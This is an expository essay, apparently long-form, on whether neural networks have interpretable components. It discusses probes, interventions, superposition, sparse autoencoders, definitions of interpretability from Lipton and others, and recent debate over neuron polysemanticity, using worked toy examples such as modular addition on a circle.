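# Do Neural Networks Have Interpretable Components? What Theory Can and Cannot Establish

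## The claim that networks have interpretable parts, and its two requirements

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, which make up most of the network's parameters, and applies a simple fixed function to the results. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the parameters, which nobody writes by hand, until the outputs fit a large body of examples.

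Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained network produces its outputs by finding parts inside it and working out what each part does. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes, they can read every parameter, record the activity of every internal unit and edit the numbers at will, yet still have no explanation and little ability to predict the response to a new prompt. Most work in the field assumes that a trained network has parts with definite roles, and that people can learn what those parts and roles are. Each assumption needs its own defence, and no accepted theory yet provides one for either.

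### What "this direction represents validity" would mean

Papers in the field often claim that a direction represents X. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), for example, makes this claim about the logical validity of an argument. To find the direction, the researchers use activations, the numbers a network computes at one of its layers for a given input. They average the activations over the arguments that the model labels valid, do the same for those it labels invalid, and subtract one average from the other.

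Take an invented layer with three neurons, a neuron being one position in the list. Suppose two arguments labelled valid give the activations (3, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 2), and two labelled invalid give (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0). Then

$$v = \mu_{\text{valid}} - \mu_{\text{invalid}} = (4, 1, 1) - (1, 2, 1) = (3, -1, 0).$$

An argument's score along this direction is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching entry of $v$. The two valid arguments score 8 and 14, and the two invalid ones score 2 and 0, so a cutoff of 5 classifies all four correctly. A rule like this, which predicts a property from the activations, is called a probe.

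In the weakest sense of "represents", an internal state represents anything it carries information about. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several disciplines use the word, describes this sense, in which a person's heart rate represents their excitement. But a network's activations depend on its input, so they carry information about a vast number of things, and later computation may not use most of it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models encode grammatical properties even when the task they trained on doesn't need them. The paper therefore distinguishes information that is present from information that later computation uses.

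Showing that a network uses a direction requires an intervention, an experiment that overwrites some of the activations and observes the change in output. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) treats any claim that a property lies along a direction as involving both measurement and intervention. In the toy layer, adding $v$ to the activations (1, 1, 2) of a rejected argument gives (4, 0, 2) and raises its score from 2 to 12. If the model now classifies the argument as valid, the direction has some causal relevance to the verdict.

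The direction could still have the wrong label. If most of the valid arguments in the sample also had believable conclusions, the subtraction would yield a direction for believability, or for some blend of the two, and pushing along it might still change the verdict. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from philosophers between a *vehicle*, the thing inside the network, and its *content*, the thing it stands for. Here the direction is the vehicle and validity is the supposed content. Because an intervention acts on the vehicle, identifying the content takes further experiments that test validity against alternatives such as believability.

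Hu and colleagues make a related distinction between causal relevance and causal role. A component's role is hard to infer from a change in output because many different roles could produce the same change, and because later units can partly compensate for those that researchers remove. A claim about role has to predict which quantities should change under an intervention and which should stay the same.

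Philosophers have tried to state such requirements as criteria. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls information, use and misrepresentation. The misrepresentation criterion requires that the activations could, in principle, misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it as a test for whether something is a representation at all. The disagreement makes little practical difference for the validity direction, since the researchers sorted arguments by the model's own verdicts, which can be mistaken. Information and use matter most. Together they give a stricter sense of representation, in which a pattern of activations stands for something and affects what the network does because it stands for that thing.

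### The parts that researchers name

A component is any part into which researchers divide a network or its activations to explain them. Components include directions, single neurons, subspaces (sets of directions taken together), groups of weights and circuits. A feature is a component of a representation that supposedly stands for one thing, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that researchers use the word for neurons, directions and nodes of circuits, with different assumptions each time.

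A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that supposedly carries out one task. For example, suppose two inputs, $x$ and $y$, are each 0 or 1. Neuron A computes $x + y$. Neuron B computes $x + y - 1$, with any negative result replaced by 0. The output is $A - 2B$, which equals 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. B's role is to cancel the output when both inputs are on. If that is right, forcing B to 0 should raise the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2 and leave the other three cases unchanged, and it does. Circuits in language models are much messier, but Hu and colleagues cite one of the same general kind, a set of interacting attention heads (units that move information between words) that picks out the indirect object of a clause.

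A layer can store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and it makes the features harder to identify. For example, two neurons can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is active, the scores along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so it's easy to tell which feature is active. When all three are active at equal strength, the directions cancel to (0, 0), the same result as when no feature is active. The scheme works only if few features are active at a time, which is what "sparse" means in this literature.

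Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \mathbf{f}_j ,$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of $n$ activations, the $\mathbf{f}_j$ are the feature directions, $m$ is much larger than $n$, and most of the strengths $a_j$ are zero. Their artificial test data had $n = 100$ and $m = 3{,}200$, with about 20 features active in each sample.

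A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to run this equation backwards. It rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, and its training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1\right],$$

the error of the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ plus a penalty on the strengths $\mathbf{z}$, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between them. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 directions for 2,304 activations. Nothing in the objective mentions meaning, or what the language model does with its activations afterwards.

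### The analogy with a compiled program

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from June 2022, Olah uses an analogy to explain why one would look for separate parts in a network. He compares the network to a computer program available only as compiled machine instructions, without the programmer's names or comments. The parameters correspond to the instructions, the architecture to the processor that runs them, the activations to the program's memory, and neurons or feature directions to its variables.

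A program with just 100 yes-or-no inputs has about $10^{30}$ possible input combinations, so nobody can understand it by going through every case. Engineers can still reverse-engineer software because the code is a compact description that covers every case. But they can't understand a line such as `y = x + 5` without knowing what `x` and `y` stand for, so they divide the program's memory into variables that they can understand one at a time. Olah concludes that interpretability researchers must likewise break activations into independently understandable pieces, except in a few special architectures that allow another approach.

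This is a good argument about what the project needs, but it doesn't show that networks meet those needs, and here the analogy with software is weaker than it looks. Software has tidy variables partly because hardware handles them efficiently and partly because programmers find them easier to think about, as Olah observes. A network has something like the hardware reason, since the fixed function applied to each neuron can encourage features to line up with neurons, but it has no programmer. Even the hardware reason often fails to produce a tidy layout, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

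### Existence and conveyance

The phrase "independently understandable pieces" contains two demands. The existence requirement is that the components named in an explanation are really in the network and do the work ascribed to them. It needn't mean that only one division is correct: Williams and colleagues argue that a network, like an organism, may have genuine mechanisms at several levels. The conveyance requirement is that people can be brought to understand what the components are and do. (The word "interpretable" can cover either demand, or both, and has other senses besides.)

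Neither requirement implies the other, so there are four possible cases.

| | People can be brought to understand it | People cannot be brought to understand it |
|---|---|---|
| **In the network, doing the work ascribed to it** | Neuron B in the toy circuit, which cancels the output when both inputs are on | A direction that reliably drives predictions and tracks a property no person could grasp (hypothetical) |
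| **Not in the network as described** | An SAE direction with a clear label that plays no part in the network's computation | A blend of several hundred directions with weights drawn at random, put forward as one unit |

Neuron B is an easy case because the whole network is small enough to describe in a paragraph. In large networks, the best candidates for interpretable parts are units like those Hu and colleagues cite from work on image models. Those units had recognisable meanings and changed the model's behaviour when researchers manipulated them.

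Components that are real but not conveyable are harder to exhibit, because an example would have to be described. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) speculates that, for pure prediction, useful concepts that people don't use probably outnumber those they do. If so, unfamiliar components would be common, but people might still be able to learn them. Whether there are alien concepts, which people cannot be brought to understand, remains open. Because such concepts might exist, being real and being conveyable are separate requirements. Olah likewise objects to defining a feature as a describable property of the input, because that definition rules out features that people don't understand.

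Experiments support the idea that people can find components understandable even when they aren't really in the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models of many sizes whose parameters were random. In many settings, the SAE directions earned automated interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. These scores measure how well a short written description predicts when a direction is active. Since a random network hasn't learned anything, the most likely explanation is that patterns in the text survive being processed by the random network, and the SAE picks them up.

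Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language models and randomised the SAEs instead, holding either the directions or the patterns of activity at or near random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 against 0.72, so even a successful intervention may be weak evidence that the SAE has found the network's own parts. The comparison is imperfect because one of the three baselines let directions turn by up to about 37 degrees from their starting points, which leaves room for a good deal of learning, and in the other two the rest of the SAE still trained. But good labels and working edits are clearly much easier to get than it is to meet the existence requirement.

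A definition of "feature" needs to rule out the random blend. The blend gives every input a score, so it represents something in the weakest sense, and it would count as a feature if any function of the input did. Olah makes the point with a "car detector" and a "car and cat detector," which a satisfactory definition ought to distinguish.

### What a theory would have to supply

For a theory to substantiate either requirement, it would need four things:

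1. A precise statement of what it claims, including what counts as a component or as a person's understanding one.
2. Conditions that someone can check on a real network (or, for conveyance, on real people).
3. A derivation that leads from the conditions to the statement.
4. A prediction that could fail, about cases that played no part in building the theory.

The usual premise behind SAEs is that an SAE which reconstructs activations well from few directions will have found the features the network uses. This premise is fairly precise, but it doesn't follow from the training objective, and it is hard to say when it holds because nobody has an independent list of a real network's features to compare against. It does make a prediction, which Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial data containing 3,200 features they had put in themselves. When all features were equally frequent, three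 of four SAE designs captured about 67% of the variation in the activations, which would usually pass as reasonably good, yet one of the three had recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design recovered 99.9%, so the features were recoverable. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four designs captured about 71% of the variation, but the best one recovered only 43% of the features and the rest 7–9%. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has recovered the features, even in data built to satisfy the superposition equation.

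Conveyance would need the same treatment. One could claim, for instance, that people who have studied a component's description will predict its activity on new inputs better than people who haven't. Deriving when this should hold would require facts about how people learn as well as facts about networks.

The field mostly has a collection of successes. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, credit it with finding many striking mechanisms in large models, but call it "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgement than on compact mathematical principles. Each sound success refutes the view that networks contain no intelligible parts. But the successes can't show how much of a network is intelligible, because researchers tend to report the components they managed to recognise. For example, someone who describes the 500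 clearest of an SAE's 73,728 directions has covered less than 1% of them.

Examples of interpretable parts don't establish a general result, but there are fair reasons to be patient about theory and to value the examples in the meantime. *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability*, a forum essay broadly in favour of such a theory, concedes that careful mathematics moves far more slowly than informal observation and has so far mostly added rigour after the fact. The essay also raises the worry that large trained networks may not be amenable to mathematics in the way that nature has been. Simon and colleagues identify a more specific obstacle, which is that functions with everyday meanings are hard to describe mathematically. Nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats in raw pixels, and that difficulty is a large part of why people train networks.

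Researchers in the field also describe its foundations as unsettled. Williams and colleagues build their argument on a 2025 review of the field's open problems. They take up several that remain unsolved, including how to decompose a network into more interpretable parts and which features a network actually uses. A year later, Simon and colleagues noted that the field still had no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Researchers instead assume informally that activations encode features, that layers combine features in circuits, and, taking conveyance for granted, that the circuits together implement algorithms people can at some level understand.

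Simon and colleagues also list assumptions about the form components take, such as that features correspond to directions (the linear representation hypothesis) and that features and circuits are located in particular parts of the network. They ask when these assumptions hold and whether they can be derived from the training process and the data. Some pragmatic researchers don't need the answer, because they mostly want targeted interventions that work in particular cases. For those who want a full explanation, Simon and colleagues include the formal definition of a feature among ten open problems that they expect a theory of learning to solve within the next decade.

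## What "interpretable" can mean

The field lacks both a formal definition of a feature and an agreed meaning for "interpretable". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the reasons machine-learning papers gave for wanting interpretable models and the properties they claimed made models interpretable. Both varied from paper to paper and sometimes conflicted, and he concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas. The same component can be interpretable in one sense but not in another, as a network that does simple arithmetic shows.

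### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo $p$ goes back to 0 on reaching $p$, much as a clock starts again at twelve. With $p = 7$ the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 3 + 5 gives 1, because 8 is one more than 7. Imagine a network, built by hand for illustration, that does these sums by placing the numbers around a circle. It stores each number $a$ as two activations,

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k a}{p},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k a}{p}\right),$$

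which are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1. The whole number $k$ fixes the size of a step. With $k = 1$ each step is one seventh of a turn, and with $k = 2$ it is two sevenths.

To add $b$, the network rotates the point for $a$ by the angle for $b$. If the two angles are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the angle-addition identities give the coordinates of the new point:

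$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

For $k = 1$, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, the activations are (−0.901, 0.434) and (−0.223, −0.975), to three decimal places. The new horizontal coordinate is 0.200 + 0.423 = 0.623, and the vertical one is 0.782. This point is one seventh of the way around the circle, at the position for the number 1.

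The network then scores every candidate answer $c$ by how well its point lines up with the new one:

$$s(c) = \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

Here candidate 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.623, 3 and 6 score −0.223, and 4 and 5 score −0.901. The network outputs the candidate with the highest score, 1, which is the correct answer.

### Transparency of the model, its parts and its training

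Lipton separates three things that people may want to understand about how a model works. *Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person, given the input and the parameters, can work through every calculation needed for the prediction in a reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but Lipton thinks that the limits of human thought narrow the range to a few orders of magnitude.

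The circle network passes at $p = 7$. It takes 6 arithmetic operations to find the new point and 3 for each candidate answer, or 27 in all. At $p = 113$ it takes 345 operations, and most people would give up before finishing. Lipton also points out that a model's size does not always match the work needed for one prediction. A network that looked up each sum in a table would need only one step, but at $p = 113$ the table would have 12,769 entries, whereas the circle network stores 226 numbers. The table is therefore easier to simulate if we count steps, but harder if we count what a person has to keep in view.

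*Decomposability* requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. For example, a branch of a decision tree (a model that applies a series of yes-or-no tests) might stand for patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. This sense is the closest to the subject of components, and whether the circle network meets it depends on how one divides the network. The stored activations are coordinates, which are easy to understand with a little trigonometry. The product $\cos\alpha\cos\beta$, which equals 0.200 in the example, is much less intuitive. It is the average of $\cos(\alpha+\beta)$ and $\cos(\alpha-\beta)$, so half of it concerns the difference between the two numbers, which is irrelevant to the task. Subtracting $\sin\alpha\sin\beta$ cancels that half. The products therefore have a puzzling mixture of roles when inspected one at a time, but the whole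 subtraction, treated as a single part, gives a coordinate of the answer.

Lipton warns against trusting intuitive explanations of a model's parts, even when the model is simple. A linear model predicts from a weighted sum of its inputs. The weight that seems to measure the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

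*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the procedure that produced the model. Researchers can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for modern deep learning. The circle network would fail this test because versions with $k = 1$, $k = 2$ and $k = 3$ give the same answer to every sum, so training has no unique solution to reach. Failing the test doesn't make the components of any one version less interpretable.

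These distinctions undermine the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent. With thousands of inputs, though, they are no longer simulatable, and they often need heavily engineered inputs to match a deep network's accuracy, which makes them less decomposable.

Lipton contrasts all three with *post-hoc interpretation*, which extracts useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. Examples include pictures of what activates a unit, lists of similar cases and written justifications. A program attached to the circle network might print "3 and 5 make 8, which is 1 more than 7". That would help a user check the answer, but the network never computes 8. Lipton worries that developers who optimise such explanations to satisfy people may produce misleading ones.

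### Predicting, describing and naming

Many researchers judge interpretability by whether people can predict what a model will do, without considering its inner workings. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, attribute to Kim and colleagues (2016) and to Miller (2019) the view that a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. The textbook chapter *Interpretability* gives this definition alongside another from Miller, the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. The circle network shows that these definitions differ. Anyone who can add modulo 7 can predict all 49 sums without knowing anything about cosines or what causes the network's answers. A network that looked up the sums would be just as predictable. Predictability is a property of behaviour, so by itself it can't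 show that any component is interpretable.

A third family of definitions requires a short description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw on the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's link between understanding and compression. On this view, people understand a set of observations when they have a shorter explanation from which they could reproduce those observations or predict further ones. The circle network fits this definition well because one formula covers every $p$. By contrast, a table of 49 randomly drawn answers can't be described much more briefly than by listing them.

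But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise, a zip file is shorter than the original and doesn't obviously help anyone understand it. They conclude that explanations are the kind of compression that facilitates understanding. This is surely right, but it makes the definition circular, since the definition was supposed to say what understanding is. The length of a description also depends on the vocabulary available. Without the word "cosine", a description of the first activation for $a$ from 0 to 6 is a list of seven values: 1, 0.623, −0.223, −0.901, −0.901, −0.223, 0.623.

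Other definitions make the vocabulary the main requirement. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability as the ability to provide explanations in terms a human can understand. These terms should come from knowledge of the task's subject or from common knowledge, and might be colours, textures and objects for images, or words for language. The survey explicitly counts the source code of the Linux operating system and a very deep decision tree as interpretable, even though a developer might find the code overwhelming and both fail simulatability.

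If "understandable terms" means everyday words, the activation −0.901 has no name. It can't be called a detector for the number 3, because 4 has the same cosine. If mathematical terms are allowed, it can be called a cosine. The two activations together are easier to describe in everyday words, because they give the position of a hand on a clock with seven hours.

The random table shows the disagreement from the other side. Suppose it has one unit for each pair of numbers.

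| Test | Circle network and its activation $\cos(2\pi a/7)$ | Random table and its unit for the pair (3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the component have an intuitive explanation? | Yes, for people who know some trigonometry | Yes, for almost anyone |
| Can a person predict the network's results? | Yes, by ordinary arithmetic | Only by memorising 49 answers |
| Does the network have a short description? | Yes | No |
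| Does the component have an everyday name? | No | Yes, "3 and 5" |

A researcher who looked only for components with everyday names would call the random table interpretable and the circle network opaque. A researcher who wanted a explanation, in a few sentences, of how the network gets its answers would conclude the opposite.

### Following the steps and knowing what the symbols refer to

People who argue about whether deep networks are less interpretable than logical systems, such as decision trees or sets of rules, often mean different things by "interpretable." Some mean that a person can follow the steps from input to output. Others mean that a person knows what the symbols in those steps refer to, which isn't necessary for following the steps.

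Lipton discusses a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. That step is easy to follow, but the variable called "asthma" also carried information about treatment, because patients with asthma had been treated more aggressively. A hospital that took the label at face value could have given these patients less of the care that had lowered their risk.

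Logical systems do have the advantage that their steps are easier to follow. A person can trace a single decision through a decision tree from the first question to the last, but no method that simple works for a deep network. This advantage shrinks as the tree grows. If a tree were large enough to imitate a modern language model, people could still trace one decision, but they would have to run the tree to learn much about how it would treat a new input.

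It is easier to know what a system's symbols refer to when people wrote the system by hand, whether or not it uses logic. An engineer who creates a variable called `temperature` decides what it refers to, although the variable may stop tracking the temperature as the program changes, as happens in many ordinary software bugs. When a procedure learns intermediate symbols from data, no engineer has decided what they refer to, and this is as true of a learned set of rules as of a network. Comparing hand-written logic with a trained network therefore mixes the difference between logic and networks with the difference between hand-written and learned systems. A fair comparison would use a logical system that can do the network's task. For tasks such as producing language, that system would also have learned much of its structure from data.

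In another sense of "interpretable", a component has a meaning because it refers to something in the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a pattern of activations is a representation when it corresponds appropriately to features of the input, and hence to the outside world. Suppose somebody uses the circle network to work out weekdays, with Monday as 0. Thursday is 3, and five days after Thursday is 1, or Tuesday. Each point on the circle then stands for a day of the week. If somebody else uses the same network to shift letters in a seven-letter alphabet, the same points stand for letters.

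Checking that the sums make sense doesn't identify the right reading either. Suppose an observer who doesn't know the code reads every number backwards, so that 3 means 4, 5 means 2 and 1 means 6. The network's calculation now reads "two days after Friday is Sunday", which is true, and so are all the other 48 sums. Six readings pass this test, because multiplying all the numbers by any fixed number from 1 to 6 keeps every sum true. Barbiero and colleagues give a similar example with Latin labels, where an observer translates "nulla" as "one" and "unum" as "zero" but still correctly judges whether the digit is even. They propose using further information to select a translation. For the weekdays, learning that the user enters Thursday as 3 would be enough.

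### Interpretable to whom, and for what

Whether a name is an everyday one or an explanation is intuitive depends on the person, which suggests that interpretability is a relation between a component, a person and a purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a version of this view, arguing that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts, prior beliefs and sense of which explanations are easy ("theory-ladenness"), and on what the interpreter wants to do with the explanation ("value-ladenness").

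Their argument for the dependence on concepts is that nobody can study a network without assumptions. Even automatic methods that use no human labels require them. A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions and that few are active at a time. Choosing a particular design adds further assumptions, for example that a feature isn't usually both weakly active and important. The researcher also relies on human preferences when looking for descriptions that people will find easy.

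What counts as interpretable depends on purpose, most clearly in how much precision people need. A rough account may be enough to monitor a model or nudge its behaviour, but a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a much more precise one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". At the finest scale, an explanation would have to include a great deal of noise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi extend the remark to the choice of metric used to measure precision.

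A small change to the circle network shows why both matter. Let it add to each score a second term with $k = 2$, at a tenth of the strength:

$$s(c) = \cos\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{7} + 0.1\cos\frac{4\pi(a+b-c)}{7}.$$

An explanation that mentions only $k = 1$ still predicts all 49 answers, but the scores it predicts are wrong by as much as 0.1. Whether it has left out a component depends on whether anyone needs more accurate scores.

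This is a good argument that there is no single best explanation for everyone, but it doesn't show that the interpreter decides whether an explanation is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves define an explanation as faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives at each layer closely match the network's. To apply this definition, we have to choose how close the match must be, but we don't have to consider what anyone finds easy to understand. The account "add the numbers and subtract 7 if necessary" gets every answer right but fails this test, whether the reader is an eight-year-old or a mathematician. So the existence requirement depends on the chosen precision, and the conveyance requirement also depends on the person.

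Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, make a similar distinction between explanation and understanding. On several standard philosophical accounts, a full list of a network's weights and inputs, together with the rules for combining them, explains its output however long the list is. Understanding also depends on the audience, so an engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist does not. On their account, people interpret an explanation that is hard to understand by producing another that is easier. They might replace an unexplained variable $v$ in the account of a breast-scan classifier with "radiologically white tissue", or replace the four products in the circle network with "turn the hand five places".

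Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, adds that we should distinguish kinds of interpretability by which parts of machine learning people want to explain and which parts they use in the explanation. For example, knowing the training data might explain why a model is accurate without explaining its activations.

Interpretability can be relative to a person and still be a matter of fact, just as a staircase may be climbable for one person and not for another. Once a researcher specifies the people, the lesson they receive and the task they must then perform, the claim can be tested, because those people may fail the task. If a paper calls a component interpretable without specifying these things, the claim is too loose to test, since almost anything could be interpretable to somebody. Lipton asks researchers to fix a specific definition whenever they make a claim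 about interpretability, and on the relational view they should usually specify an audience and a purpose as well.

### Whether the term can be defined

Maya Krishnan has questioned whether the word "interpretable" is worth keeping. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri 2021), a summary of her paper, gives three arguments. First, defining "interpretable" as "understandable to people" is unhelpful because it doesn't specify what understanding is, or whether people must understand the prediction, the inner workings or the justification. Second, a causal account of a network needn't justify its output. It may be like answering "Why do you think so?" by reporting which neurons fired. Third, people mostly want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as fairness or reliability, which they might reach in other ways.

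Erasmus and colleagues reply that there may well be other routes to those goals, but it doesn't follow that people should stop defining interpretability. If anything, the confusion between explanation, understanding and interpretation is a reason to define the terms better. According to Pedeferri, Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the terms.

Her point about justification is the hardest to answer, but it applies to some networks more than others. The circle network computes its answer using the angle-addition identities, which also prove that the answer is correct. A causal account of any network that has learned a valid method will contain a justification. A complete account of a network that diagnoses illness from a loose collection of correlations may justify very little, but it could still be useful to someone who wants to know what components the network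 has. The argument that interpretability is only a means to an end also has less force here, because the structure of a network is a scientific question whether or not there are better ways to make systems fair.

Murphy, the author of a machine-learning textbook, made a different objection in 2023. Barbiero and colleagues quote him as denying that a universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. They reply with a definition. Let $m$ be the model, $h$ the user's own way of reasoning and $\tau$ a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input $x$,

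$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x)).$$

In words, translating the model's answer gives the same result as translating the input and letting the user work out the answer. The paper calls this "inference equivariance". With weekdays, the network turns 3 and 5 into 1, which translates to Tuesday. The user translates 3 to Thursday, counts five days on and also reaches Tuesday. If the two routes agree for only some inputs, the model is partially interpretable.

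The definition applies to any function, but it can't distinguish interpretable models from others until a user is specified. If $h$ could be anything, one could choose a copy of the model written in other symbols, and every model would count as interpretable. Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is interpretable in principle and that interpretability is relative to a user, and they describe their definition as not universal. The dispute with Murphy is therefore smaller than it looks. A formula that includes a term for the user can be general and mathematical, but it can't determine by itself whether a model is interpretable.

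Checking every case one by one is also impractical, even for a picture of 100 black-or-white pixels, which has as many cases as Olah's program with 100 yes-or-no inputs. Barbiero and colleagues propose checking a smaller set of variables, called concepts, that keep all the information in the input that matters for the answer. With 10 yes-or-no concepts, there would be only 1,024 cases. They define a concept as a set of sentences paired with a set of objects. The objects are all those for which every sentence is true, and the sentences are all those true of every object. A sound translation changes the sentences but keeps the same objects, as when "red" becomes "rubrum". They prove that such variables and translations are necessary and sufficient for checking the equation in fewer steps than the full table needs.

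This is useful guidance for someone designing a new model, who can train it to make its decisions through familiar concepts. It establishes less about existing networks. The usual assumption that data can be compressed implies that a few variables may be enough, but not that those variables will match concepts people already have. The equation also compares only inputs and outputs, so the circle network and a table of the same sums both satisfy it.

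Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, address this last gap. An overlapping team now holds that the ability to predict a model's output is essential but isn't enough, since it doesn't show that users understand the internal behaviour. To inference equivariance they add three conditions:

- The model should keep only the information that the task needs.
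- Its variables should mean the same as the user's own concepts.
- It should belong to a class of models that the user can reason about.

The circle network meets the information condition once it has computed the new point, because it has reduced 49 pairs of numbers to 7 points. Whether it meets the other two conditions depends on the user. Most people don't think of coordinates when they add, and someone who can reason only about weighted sums won't be able to follow the step where the network multiplies activations. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) likewise includes the user's limits in its requirements, which are concept alignment, formal interaction and bounded reasoning.

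*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* raises two objections to the definition by symmetries. The first is that the definition leaves unclear how violating each condition would show up as a concrete failure of existing methods. The second is that it risks a streetlight effect, in which researchers look only for structure that fits human concepts and miss other structure that affects the model's behaviour. The first objection seems fair, and answering it would make the definition much more useful. The streetlight effect is a danger only if researchers forget that existence and conveyance are separate requirements, and treat a definition of what a given person can understand as a guide to what is in the network.

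## What a component is, and what it takes for one to exist

Knowing what a person can understand doesn't tell us which parts a network has. Each kind of component, from single neurons to groups of weights, suits a network organised in a particular way, and real networks seem to be organised in more than one way.

### Neurons

The simplest candidate for a component is a single neuron. This fits a network that represents one concept per neuron. Williams and colleagues cite early work on image classifiers which suggested that some neurons behave this way, for example with one responding to red and another to vertical edges.

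Neurons are the wrong choice of component for some layers. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores "cat" along the direction (1, 1) and "car" along (1, −1). A cat raises the activation of both neurons, while a car raises the first and lowers the second, so neither neuron has a single meaning. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and they often attribute this to superposition. But this layer stores only two features in two neurons, along perpendicular directions, so there is no superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this arrangement as one of three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The other two are features encoded non-linearly and compositional representations that contain no features.

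In "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons are far less polysemantic than researchers had thought. His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years researchers took it as evidence that networks arbitrarily combine unrelated concepts in one neuron. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a pointed, V-shaped outline. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes reduce its activation. He believes neurons usually start with one concept and add related ones during training. A neuron in a language model might respond first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself".

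Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open language model, counted the "poles" of neurons, which apparently means it treated each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons, he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in 2023 but now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

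With 500 neurons the sampling error is only about four percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the increase, but a change in the test might explain much of it. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, praises the work but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes earlier research in which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of neurons, or 60% after the researchers changed the function applied to each neuron, though that change may also have hidden other features. These percentages depend on the model, the tools and how strictly "single meaning" is defined, so none of them measures how interpretable neurons are in general.

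Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. He also doubts that knowing each neuron's main function would fully explain the network, because a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something quite different when a neuron for socks is also active. This seems right, but it doesn't undermine the more modest claim that neurons are often a good place to start.

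### Directions, subspaces and SAE elements

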